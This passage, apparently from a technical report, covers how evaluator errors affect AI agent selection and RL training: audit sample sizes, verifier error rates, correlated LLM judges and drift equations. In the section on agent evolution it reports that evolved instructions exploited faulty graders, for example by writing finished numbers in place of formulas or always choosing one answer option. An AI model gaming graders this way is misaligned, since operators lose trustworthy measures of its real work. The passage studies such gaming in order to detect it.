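The precision of the false positive rate depends on the number of wrong outputs in the sample, not on the sample's total size. Suppose the rate has been 10%, and the operator wants to notice if it rises to 20%. A one-sided test at the 5% level raises a false alarm at most one time in twenty, and 80% power means that it catches a real rise four times out of five. The usual approximation for the number of known-wrong outputs is

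n = ((1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.842 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) / (0.2 − 0.1))² ≈ 69

If a quarter of the agent's outputs are wrong, the auditor has to check about 276 outputs to find 69 wrong ones. If 5% are wrong, the auditor has to check about 1,380. So as agents improve, the auditor has to check more outputs to learn how the evaluator treats their mistakes.

Even these figures are optimistic. Because counts are whole numbers, a test on 69 wrong outputs is significant only if the evaluator accepts at least 12 of them, so its power is only 75%. An exact calculation gives a requirement of 78 wrong outputs. The formula also treats the old rate of 10% as known. If that rate came from an earlier audit of the same size, each of the two audits needs about 157 wrong outputs, or 628 outputs per audit when a quarter are wrong.

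These numbers apply to each agent separately, so a random sample of all outputs can include too few from rarely chosen agents. If one agent does 95% of the work, a random sample of 400 outputs contains about 20 from all the others together. It is better to audit a fixed number of outputs from each agent, and to run the rarely chosen agents on extra tasks in the background when they have not produced enough.

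### What researchers have measured

Gupta and Joshi's survey, published in October 2026, is the broadest collection of measured error rates. They searched arXiv, Google Scholar and OpenReview for work published up to September 2026, followed the references of four starting papers, and read in full the papers that passed a first screening. For each of the 58 studies they kept, they recorded what the verifier was, the source and direction of its errors, and how those errors affected training. Because the studies used different models and different standards of truth, they compare the direction of errors rather than averaging their size. Almost all of the evidence comes from training language models, mostly on mathematics, and none of it comes from selecting among agents.

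Three of the evaluators in the survey show how different the errors can be:

| Evaluator | False positive rate | False negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model verifier on the same problems | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The last two have similar values of J, but one tends to accept wrong answers and the other tends to reject correct ones. The AceMath figures come from a test with artificially corrupted wrong answers, which may be easier to catch than natural ones.

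Rule-based mathematics checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues tested three popular ones, which recognised 86% of correct answers on average, 78% on the hardest mathematics set, and less than 60% on general science questions. Trivial differences in how an answer is written often cause these errors. In Xin's audit, the four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten correct answers, and spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of one checker's failures. Two settings of the same software library disagreed on half of the answers. A selection system with such a checker would penalise agents for formatting, such as ending a correct answer with a full stop.

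Huang and colleagues also report a precision above 99%, meaning that more than 99% of the accepted answers were correct. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that are accepted, can still be higher than 1%. If an agent gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, a checker that accepts 86% of the correct answers accepts 774 of them. With a precision of 99%, it also accepts about 8 of the 100 wrong answers, so its false positive rate is about 8%.

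Software tests tend to err in the other direction, accepting a wrong program when no test covers its fault. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, a program that searched for weaknesses found a wrong fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. That figure is the share of tasks whose tests were shown to accept at least one wrong fix, and the share of ordinary wrong fixes that pass could be much lower. Zhang points out that a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so more rounds do not average the error out. Tests can also reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of the tests that a language model had written to repair weak suites were defective and rejected the correct solution.

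Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of an evaluator's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, more than on whether it is a rule, a test suite or a model. This is a good reason not to reuse an error rate from the literature.

Published rates are also easy to misread. *TinyV* studied a checker on a mathematics dataset, and according to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of the 226,000 responses the checker rejected were correct. The abstract can give the impression that the checker wrongly rejected over 38% of all responses. The false negative rate is the share of all correct responses that the checker rejects, so it can't be calculated from the rejected responses alone.

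Even a carefully measured error rate can be wrong for other material. About half of the image benchmark ImageNet-Hard comes from sources other than ImageNet. For that half, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used automatic judges to estimate the share of wrong labels, then corrected the estimates for the judges' own errors. The corrected share ranged from 42% to 87% using error rates borrowed from four sets of ImageNet images, compared with 48% using rates measured against human labels.

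### Why an early audit goes out of date

An audit before launch measures the evaluator on the outputs the agents produce at that time. Later, the system selects different agents and developers update them, so the evaluator has to judge outputs with different mistakes.

The clearest measurement comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which used 15 language models both to solve problems and to check one another's solutions without an answer key. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics, its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepted, was 32% for answers from the small Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for answers from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The paper calculated these rates only on problems that every model got wrong at least once, so the gap does not simply reflect the strong model's wrong answers coming from harder problems. Weak models often contradict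 themselves, which is easy to spot. A strong model that misses a case early on tends to reason consistently from there, and the result looks like a good solution.

Zhou and colleagues compared different models at one point in time and did not follow one model as it improved. Their comparison is the more relevant one for selection, because a selection system replaces one agent with another. Suppose it replaces an agent that is wrong 50% of the time with one that is wrong 20% of the time, and the evaluator's false positive rate rises from 32% to 83%. The new agent makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but the evaluator accepts slightly more of them, 166 per 1,000 outputs instead of 160.

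The false negative rate depends more on the tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that the verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. This seems to happen because a verifier without an answer key often solves the problem itself and compares the results, so it rejects a correct answer when its own is wrong. An audit on easy tasks would miss almost all of these errors.

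An evaluator can also get worse because of the training it controls. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, without an answer key. The model answered each problem several times, and any answer that matched the most common one earned a reward. Early on, this worked as well as training with the correct answers. But Gupta and Joshi report one run in which the reward kept rising while reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match what an answer key would have given, fell from roughly 0.80 to 0.48 over about 260 steps.

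Suppose, for example, that the right answer is 15, and eight attempts give 12, 12, 15 and five other wrong numbers. The evaluator rewards the most common answer, 12, which is wrong. The five other wrong numbers correctly get no reward, so five of the eight rewards are correct. Training then makes 12 more common. Once all eight attempts give 12, all of them are rewarded, and none of the rewards is correct.

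The researchers varied the settings, but nearly every run eventually declined, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. A short pilot would have missed the problem, and one with few problems might have missed it too. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that this kind of training was stable on up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong on 512 or more. A bias that pushes all answers the same way is rewarded on every problem at once, so it can grow faster when there are more problems.

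A selection system with fixed agents would not decline in quite this way, because its agents do not learn to agree. But if it scores agents by whether they agree with one another, several agents built on the same model could form a majority and be rewarded for the mistakes they share.

### Using language models as auditors

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so a panel of language models could do the audit instead. If the models made independent mistakes, a majority vote would quickly become very reliable as the panel grew. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether their mistakes are independent, using nine models from seven developers. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled.

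Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors coincided, and converted the result into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18 votes. Adding more similar judges cannot raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two further datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

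The low accuracy partly reflects the choice of task, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people often disagree about too. The correlation between judges' errors seems to extend beyond this task. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, nine judges again provided only about as much information as two independent judges would.

All nine models agreed on 319 items, but their verdict was wrong on 29 of them. An audit that saves labour by sending people only the outputs on which the models disagree would miss all 29 errors. It therefore also needs to check some unanimous verdicts at random.

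A more promising approach, called prediction-powered inference, combines many cheap verdicts from a language-model judge with a few trusted labels from experts. Suppose the judge scores 10,000 of an agent's outputs and accepts 78% of them. Experts also check 200 outputs and find 148 correct (74%), while the judge accepts 160 of the same 200 (80%). The judge's acceptance rate is 6 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate of the agent's accuracy is 72%.

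Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much it can save. With random sampling, no unbiased method beats an optimally weighted version of this estimate, and each trusted label then counts for at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the truth. They also proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the agent is right, provided it agrees at least half the time. The factor is then at most 2. If measuring an agent's accuracy would take 400 expert labels without a judge, it takes at least 200 with one, even if the judge scores millions of outputs.

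In the audit of agents A and B, the evaluator agreed with the investigator on 365 of 400 outputs (91%), while the agents were right on only 75%, so the limit of 2 does not apply. The correlation in the table gives ρ² = 0.58, which means each label could count as up to 2.4 labels. If the agents improved until they were right more often than the evaluator, this factor would drop to 2 or less.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on existing benchmarks. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded 2 only when the strongest models of the time judged a much weaker one, and it was often well below 2. As an exception, they note that savings can be larger when checking an output is much easier than producing it, as with many puzzles and some software. Dividing the outputs into groups before sampling can also help, though in their experiments it rarely changed the conclusion for strong models.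 *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also allows for different error rates in different groups of outputs, because a judge's reliability varies between them.

The theorem is about an agent's accuracy. To estimate the evaluator's false positive rate, the auditor still needs trusted labels to identify outputs that are wrong.

The correction is needed even when the judge's agreement rate is high. A judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time can overrate one agent by 15 percentage points and underrate another by 15. Without further information, its scores reliably rank two agents only if their true accuracies differ by more than 30 points.

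### What to watch in operation

The most important plot shows each agent's audited accuracy next to its average reward. If the reward rises and audited accuracy does not, the system is learning to satisfy the evaluator without producing better work. A plot for the whole system is not enough, because one agent's gains can offset another's losses.

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies that train language models. Most of it carries over to selection:

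| What Gupta and Joshi ask training studies to report | A counterpart for a selection system |
|---|---|
| The verifier's identity, version, settings and coverage | The same, with the date of every change |
| Both error rates, or J, with an interval, on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training | Both error rates for each agent, at launch and whenever its share of the work has changed a lot |
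| A trusted reward beside the training reward | Audited accuracy beside the average reward |
| Tests of model-based verifiers with adversarial responses | Deliberately wrong outputs, sent to the evaluator at intervals |
| Results for each problem and category | Results for each type of task |
| Audited reference labels and released verdicts | Spot checks of the answer key, and stored outputs and verdicts |

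Coverage, the share of outputs on which the evaluator returns a verdict, is easy to overlook. One checker in Xin's audit returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the rewritten correct answers, but accepted every one it judged. Another judged all of them and accepted 95.2%. The first checker needs protection against crashes, while the second needs better rules. The effect on selection depends on how the system handles a missing verdict. If it counts one as −1, it penalises correct work, especially from agents whose answers are hard to read. If it skips the update, it learns nothing from those tasks.

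A larger audit budget allows problems to be detected sooner. If the bank checks 40 outputs a week from each agent, and a quarter of them are wrong, it takes about seven weeks to collect the 69 wrong outputs needed to notice that the false positive rate has doubled. By then, a system that handles thousands of payments a day may have shifted most of its work to the wrong agent. It makes sense to concentrate the checking on agents that are new, recently updated or quickly gaining work, and to hold an agent's share steady until there are enough results. Some of the budget should also go to Zhang's inexpensive pre-launch check, which samples 16 solutions per task to find the weak tests.

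## What random errors do to the choice of agent

The effect of random errors on selection follows from the formula that links an agent's acceptance rate to its true accuracy. The formula comes from adding up the correct outputs and the wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts. With a for the true accuracy, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates,

acceptance rate = a × (1 − FNR) + (1 − a) × FPR = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × a = FPR + J × a

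If the error rates are the same for every agent and J is positive, the better agent has the higher acceptance rate, and a system with unlimited time would rank the agents exactly as it would with a perfect evaluator. (If the rates differ between agents, the ranking can reverse.)

Suppose one agent is right 80% of the time and another 70%. An evaluator that accepts 10% of wrong outputs and rejects 20% of correct ones has a J of 0.7. It accepts 66% of the first agent's outputs and 59% of the second's, so the better agent still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7.

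Random errors also slow the system. J multiplies every difference between an agent's mean reward and the overall average, so the preferences follow the same average path at J times the speed. The system that began with a 95% chance of choosing the worse of two agents needed about 620 rounds to return to even chances with a perfect evaluator, and would need about 2,070 with J = 0.3.

### Telling agents apart takes many more trials

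The slower pace is only part of the cost, because a smaller gap is also easier to confuse with luck. The usual approximation for the number of trials each agent needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The constants correspond to a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. With a perfect evaluator, the acceptance rates equal the true accuracies, 0.8 and 0.7, so n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290. The table gives the figure for other evaluators, and for a pair of much weaker agents.

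| Evaluator | J | Trials per agent, 80% against 70% | Trials per agent, 20% against 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 290 | 196 |
| 10% false positives, 20% false negatives | 0.7 | 746 | 518 |
| 40% false positives, 30% false negatives | 0.3 | 4,080 | 4,300 |
| 70% false negatives only | 0.3 | 3,030 | 745 |
| 70% false positives only | 0.3 | 1,200 | 3,310 |

The number of trials needed grows roughly with 1/J², because J shrinks the gap and the formula squares the gap. These numbers are large for the field. The Santander experiment ran for 250 rounds with seven agents, or about 36 trials per agent if spread evenly. That is an eighth of what a perfect evaluator needs to separate 80% from 70%.

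The same noise affects a selection system, even though it runs no significance tests. If the designer leaves the learning rate alone, a low J slows the average movement but leaves the individual steps about as erratic. Luck then has more influence on which agent wins, and early luck can reinforce itself. To keep luck's influence constant, the designer has to cut the learning rate in proportion to J, and the number of rounds then rises with 1/J² as well.

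Choosing after a single trial of each agent is barely better than tossing a coin. If the system picks the agent whose output the evaluator accepted, and picks at random when the verdicts are the same, it chooses the better agent with probability

50% + J × (difference in true accuracy) / 2

For the agents that are right 80% and 70% of the time, this is 55% with a perfect evaluator, 53.5% with J = 0.7 and 51.5% with J = 0.3.

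The evaluators in the last two rows of the table have the same J, but they differ greatly in how hard they are to learn from. When the agents are good, an evaluator that makes only false positives is much easier to learn from than one that makes only false negatives. The first evaluator never rejects a correct output, so each of its rare rejections proves that the agent made a mistake. When the agents are poor, the order reverses, because an evaluator that makes only false negatives never accepts a wrong output, so each acceptance proves that the agent succeeded.

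### The drift equation of Rad and colleagues

Rad and colleagues derived the corresponding result for GRPO, the training method that compares several answers to the same problem. They follow p, the share of a model's answers to a problem that are wrong. In the limit of many small steps,

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × [p(1 − p)]² × C

Here η is the learning rate, and σ = √(q(1 − q)) is the standard deviation of the reward, where q = 1 − FNR − J × p is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. C is positive and is larger when the model concentrates on a few ways of reasoning. It equals the sum of the squares of each correct approach's share of the correct answers, plus the sum of the squares of each wrong approach's share of the wrong answers.

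The verifier's acceptance rate is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones by J, and GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation σ, so a correct answer's average advantage over a wrong one is J/σ. A factor p(1 − p) enters because the model has to produce both correct and wrong answers for GRPO to compare them. The same factor enters a second time because a softmax probability changes slowly near 0 or 1.

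Every factor except J is positive, so the share of wrong answers falls towards zero if J is above 0 and rises towards 100% if J is below 0. If J is exactly 0, the share only drifts randomly.

Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". When J is above zero, noise changes how long training takes but not where it ends. They estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. The model's initial accuracy can matter far more. With a perfect verifier, a model that is wrong 99% of the time on a problem improves more than 100 times more slowly than one that is wrong half the time.

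The equations also predict that a single approach eventually replaces all the others. Suppose a model has three correct approaches to a problem, which make up 50%, 30% and 20% of its correct answers. The squares of these shares add up to 0.38. When J is positive, an approach's share of the correct answers grows if it is above that sum and shrinks if it is below. The first approach therefore grows and the other two shrink, although all three are equally good. The sum rises as the leading approach grows, and eventually only that approach is left. The wrong approaches become more equal in share as they disappear.

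The selection update does something similar, because it weights each change by the agent's current chance of selection. Suppose agents A and B are both right 80% of the time and have selection chances of 50% and 30%, while agent C is right 60% of the time and has the remaining 20%. With a perfect evaluator, A's preference rises by an average of 0.04η a round and B's by only 0.024η. A pulls ahead of B, though they are equally good, just because the system was already more likely to select it. So a high concentration of selection on one agent is not evidence that it is better than the runner-up.

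### The code-generation experiments

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They used a test suite to check each program, then flipped its verdicts at random to produce a chosen pair of error rates. For each pair, they ran the training five times for 1,410 steps, with eight answers per problem, and measured accuracy on 594 other problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of them.

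| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning changes at J = 0, as the theory predicts. Above zero, the gains also shrink about as much as expected if noise slows training and every run stops at the same step. With J = 0.7, the model made 73% of the progress it made with clean rewards. None of the runs was long enough to test the theory's claim about where training ends, and Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about the final accuracy.

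In the bottom row, accuracy fell much further than the equation predicts. A J of −0.1 should lower accuracy about a third as fast as a J of 0.3 raises it, yet the model lost nearly all its accuracy. One explanation in the paper is that the software gave zero reward to any answer over the length limit. If the failing model wrote longer answers, this added false negatives and pushed the real J below −0.1. Whatever the cause, a slightly negative J did severe damage here, so an operator whose audit cannot rule out a negative J should not let the system learn from that evaluator.

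At J = 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives, and the paper warns that they are especially dangerous. It says this agrees with its formula for late training, but the formula implies that false negatives do more harm. The share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the training time, if there are no false negatives, but only in proportion to 1/t if there are some.

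The general equation resolves the conflict. Late training means that nearly all answers are correct, whereas this model was right only 13% of the time when it started. At that accuracy, σ is 0.19 with false negatives only and 0.44 with false positives only, so the equation gives learning that is about 2.3 times faster with the false negatives. For this pair of evaluators the advantage switches sides at an accuracy of 50%, in line with the two columns of the earlier table. "False positives are worse" is thus a rule for weak agents when errors are random. If the agents are right 80% of the time, random false negatives do more damage. (False positives that an agent can learn to trigger are a different problem.)

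### Where random errors cost more than time

Some models tolerate a lot of noise. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for every answer to a randomly chosen share of them. When they did this for 40% of the problems, J was 0.2, but accuracy on a standard test still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. At 50%, where J is 0, training failed.

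Another model did far worse with a better verifier. Gupta and Joshi report from the same study that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions. J was 0.4, so the errors should only have slowed the model's learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to its weak reasoning ability, since the model also did poorly with clean rewards.

They argue that Qwen tolerates random reward errors because a wrong answer often contains useful reasoning, so rewarding it still teaches the model to reason. To test this, they stopped checking answers and rewarded phrases such as "First I need to". Qwen's accuracy still reached 70.21% before declining. This suggests that the model already had most of the skill, and that almost any encouragement to reason step by step brought it out.

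Results cited by Gupta and Joshi support that view. Purely random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on the same test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that Qwen had seen the test problems before. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, so the literature probably makes random errors look more harmless than they are. In a selection system with fixed agents, the agents have no hidden skill for the rewards to bring out, and the system learns nothing if J is 0.

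The effect also depends on whether the errors hit whole groups of answers or single ones. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained several models on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. For Qwen3 8B, reversing all verdicts on a random 20% of groups left the average test score within 1 point of the 0.890 reached without reversals, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 2 points. From 40%, the score dropped substantially. These estimates are rough, and the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing the verdicts on individual answers, or of individual tests, at a rate of just 10% lowered the best score by about 3 to 5 points.

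Lv and colleagues had assumed the opposite, that errors on single answers would do little except slow convergence, so they reversed the verdicts on whole questions. The way GRPO compares answers to the same problem probably explains the measured result. If all eight answers are correct, reversing all eight verdicts leaves them equal, and the model learns nothing from them. Reversing one verdict marks a correct answer as worse than the others, and GRPO magnifies that difference when it divides by the small spread. Lv and colleagues used PPO, an older training method that does not compare answers within a group.

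A selection system usually gets one verdict on one output, so its errors are like those on single answers. The reassuring figures of 20% or 30% come from the other kind of error and do not apply to selection.

Natural errors can also be more harmful than random ones. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with the real tests. They ran each of these two experiments only once. In their random-error experiments, they generated new errors each time a problem came up, so they did not test the effect of permanent blind spots.

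### When the loss becomes permanent

Even purely random errors lower the final result if the system cannot wait long enough, as when it has a fixed budget. If a company retires each agent after 1,000 tasks, the evaluator with J = 0.7 can usually distinguish an agent that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time, but the evaluators with J = 0.3 cannot.

A KL penalty, which developers often add to keep a model from changing too much, does similar damage, and longer training does not repair it. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, the penalty adds a pull back towards the original share of wrong answers. Training stops improving the model where this pull balances the push from the rewards. A lower J weakens the push, so the balance lies closer to where the model started.

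Suppose the model starts with 50% wrong answers, the penalty's weight is one-twentieth of the learning rate, and C is 1. With a perfect verifier, the share of wrong answers settles at about 3%. If the verifier randomly accepts 25% of wrong answers and rejects 25% of correct ones, J is 0.5 and the share settles at about 11%, however long training continues. Similarly, in a selection system with a penalty that pulls its preferences back towards equal shares, the worse agents would keep more work the noisier the evaluator was.

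Gupta and Joshi use this result to explain a study by El Mansouri and colleagues that seemed to contradict the optimistic ones. In that study, random errors lowered results by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The runs used a fixed length and a KL penalty but not clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much one update can change a model. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the result with noisy rewards by about 6 points, so the set-up caused part of the loss.

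### A large test of selecting agent components

The experiments so far all trained a model. The closest large test of selection itself comes from *The Resolution Hypothesis*, in which Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied "agent evolution". The language model stays fixed, and a program rewrites what surrounds it, such as the prompt, a document of instructions called a skill, stored notes from earlier tasks, or the code that runs the agent. The system scores each new version and usually keeps it if it scores higher. The researchers hypothesize that the program does produce better versions, but that the process stalls because the scores are too noisy to identify them.

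They split the variance of a reported score into two parts:

variance of a score = σ² + τ²

σ² is the evaluation noise, meaning how much the score changes when the same version attempts the same tasks again. (This σ is unrelated to the one in the drift equation.) The noise comes mostly from the agent, which does a task differently each time, so it would remain even with a perfect evaluator. Random errors in the evaluator would add to it. τ² is how much true quality differs between the versions that independent runs of the same method produce.

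To measure both parts, Zeng and colleagues completed 1,030 runs of seven methods, using six language models and four benchmarks, and recorded over 2.1 million attempts at test tasks. σ ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 percentage points and τ from 0 to 12.3. For a typical method on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, the score from one run, evaluated once, had a standard deviation of about 4 points.

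They compared this noise with the improvements that researchers report. Across 171 results in nine papers, the new method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of those results came with an estimate of variance, and only six averaged over more than one run. The number of runs that each method needs before a gap of Δ points becomes reliable is

N = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / Δ)² × (σ² + τ²)

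which is the earlier sample-size formula applied to whole runs. For a gap of 3.4 points, the results are:

| Benchmark | Runs needed, each version scored once | Runs needed, each version scored many times | How often a single run identifies the best of four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 5 | 1 | 67% |
| OfficeQA | 10 | 5 | 51% |
| ALFWorld | 19 | 9 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench | 23 | 3 | 33% |

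Guessing would identify the best method 25% of the time. The middle columns show how much repeated scoring helps. On Terminal-Bench, most of the variance is evaluation noise, so scoring each version many times reduces the number of runs needed from 23 to 3. On OfficeQA, the runs themselves differ more, so repeated scoring only halves the number needed.

### Good candidates that selection could not find

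Zeng and colleagues next tested whether better versions existed. They had a program write 100 skills and tested each one 16 times on ten new Terminal-Bench tasks. Choosing the best skill for each task gave an estimated success rate of 61.8%, against an average of 49.2%. Most of that difference is luck, since the highest of 100 noisy scores tends to be too high. Simulations with 100 equally good skills gave 58.4%, which leaves about 3.4 points of real difference.

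They also highlight a skill that scored 57.5% across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average. This lead could be due to chance, because with 160 attempts per skill, the best of 100 identical skills could score as much as 10 points above the mean.

A second pool of 100 skills was used to test whether selection could find the good ones. Each selection rule used one or two attempts per skill, and the remaining attempts measured true quality. A rule that compared one attempt from each of two skills picked the better skill 49.7% of the time. Language models that read the full record of an attempt did no better, at 45.4% to 49.0%. An estimated 62.1% of the skills that the first rule accepted as improvements were worse than the ones they replaced, but the interval around that estimate is too wide to tell whether the rule was worse than accepting skills at random.

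An accuracy near 50% is about the best we can expect from one attempt per skill. Even if two skills differ by 8 points and the grading is perfect, one attempt each identifies the better one only 54% of the time. The finding shows that the systems used far too few attempts, but not whether scores from more attempts would be informative.

A further experiment by Zeng and colleagues suggests that random errors lead to worse choices of agent. They ran one method 16 times, averaging 16 attempts per task before each decision instead of relying on one. The mean final score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best run's score from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single attempts, a mediocre version sometimes got a very high score by luck, and later versions could not replace it because they could not match that score. Averaging requires 16 times as many attempts for each decision.

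The same luck makes a system's own records misleading. In runs of two methods on Terminal-Bench, the recorded scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers scored the saved versions again, eight times per task, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.4. The systems had kept whichever versions happened to score well in each round, without getting better. To check whether a selection system has improved, an operator should run the chosen agent on new tasks and ignore the scores that led to its selection.

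### The large gains came mostly from faulty grading

Some papers nevertheless report gains of 10 to 40 points, which are far too large to be noise. Zeng and colleagues audited gains on twelve benchmarks. For most of the benchmarks, they read the evolved instructions, picked the sentence that seemed most responsible for the improvement, and added only that sentence to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with gains above 3 points, the added sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

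In most cases, the sentence exploited a fault in the grading. The grader released for SpreadsheetBench read every formula as an empty cell, so the winning instruction was to write finished numbers instead of formulas. Some questions in LiveMathematicianBench, a multiple-choice test, included an option saying that another answer is correct but a stronger result can be proven. This option was correct all 85 times it appeared, and the winning instruction was to choose it. After the researchers repaired the graders and rescored the same versions, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

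These faults are systematic errors, but random noise helps explain why the systems found them. Suppose a single run has a standard deviation of 4 points. By the formula above, an advantage of 17.6 points is clear after one run, while an advantage of 0.8 points takes about 390 runs. Noisy selection therefore misses small improvements and keeps large ones, and a trick that earns undeserved credit on nearly every task raises the score by a large amount. The SpreadsheetBench trick added about 30 points under the faulty grader, and all eight runs of one method with the smallest model found it. Under the repaired grader it added about 6 points, because some formulas still failed, and only 2 of 12 new versions kept it.

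Some large gains persisted. On HotpotQA, a test of answering questions from several articles, 5 to 8 points remained after the repair because the agents had learned to find more of the relevant articles. On ALFWorld, a simulated household where the audit found no grading fault, two methods gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models. The original agent remembered only its last two steps, and one run that changed only this setting gained 29 points. A real improvement and a grading trick can therefore raise scores by similar amounts, and telling them apart requires checking the grading.

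## How early rewards turn into lasting dominance

The same evaluator error can do more harm early in a run than later, because the choice of agent also affects what the system learns next. Each reward sends more tasks to the chosen agent and fewer to the others. The evaluator scores only the agent that did the task, so the system collects less evidence that another agent could be better, while the chosen agent gets more chances to earn rewards.

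### A few mistaken acceptances at the start

Suppose agent A is right 80% of the time, agent B is right 60% of the time, and both start with a 50% chance of selection. The system happens to pick B, and the evaluator accepts its wrong output. Then the same thing happens again. The table shows B's chance of selection after such a streak, using the plain update and a reward of +1 each time.

| Acceptances of B in a row | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 1 |
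|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 51.2% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 82.3% |
| 3 | 53.7% | 86.9% |
| 10 | 61.0% | 95.4% |

At the lower rate, three mistakes barely matter. At the higher rate, they give B almost seven tasks in eight.

Now suppose the evaluator makes no more mistakes after the third round. B is still right more often than wrong, so its average reward is +0.2. At the higher learning rate, each round that goes to B widens its lead in preference by 0.05 on average. A round that goes to A narrows the lead by 1.04 on average, but A gets only about one round in eight, so recovery depends on those few rounds. The high learning rate also makes these corrections large, so many runs recover quickly. In an unlucky run, B collects several more rewards first, and A's rounds become even rarer.

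### Rewarding whatever was tried

B gained from its turns even though it was the worse agent. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of learning committal and traces it to the baseline, a number that the system subtracts from each reward before the update. A fixed baseline does not change the average direction of learning, but it does change the effect of a single trial. If every reward is still positive after the subtraction, trying an option always makes the system more likely to choose it again, however bad the option is. With a high baseline, most trials make the option just tried less likely, so the system keeps trying others.

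Scoring outputs as +1 or −1, as the Santander experiments did, is the same as scoring them 1 or 0, subtracting a baseline of 0.5 and doubling the result. An agent therefore gains from its own turns, on average, if the evaluator accepts its outputs more than half the time. This can change if the system's current average reward is subtracted from each reward. When the agents are equally likely to be chosen, that average is 0.4, so B's mean reward falls from +0.2 to −0.2 and B loses from its own turns on average.

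Chung and colleagues tested committal learning on two options with fixed rewards of 1 and 0, using a baseline of −1, which turns the rewards into 2 and 1. They did 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that got stuck on the worse option rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

They used natural policy gradient, a variant of the plain update that divides each step by the chosen option's probability. Its steps don't shrink as one option takes over, unlike those of the plain update. The next table compares the two using the same rewards and baseline, a step size of 0.5 and equal starting probabilities.

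| Times in a row the system has chosen the worse option | Chance of the better option, natural gradient | Chance of the better option, plain update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 44% |
| 3 | 9% | 34% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 17% |
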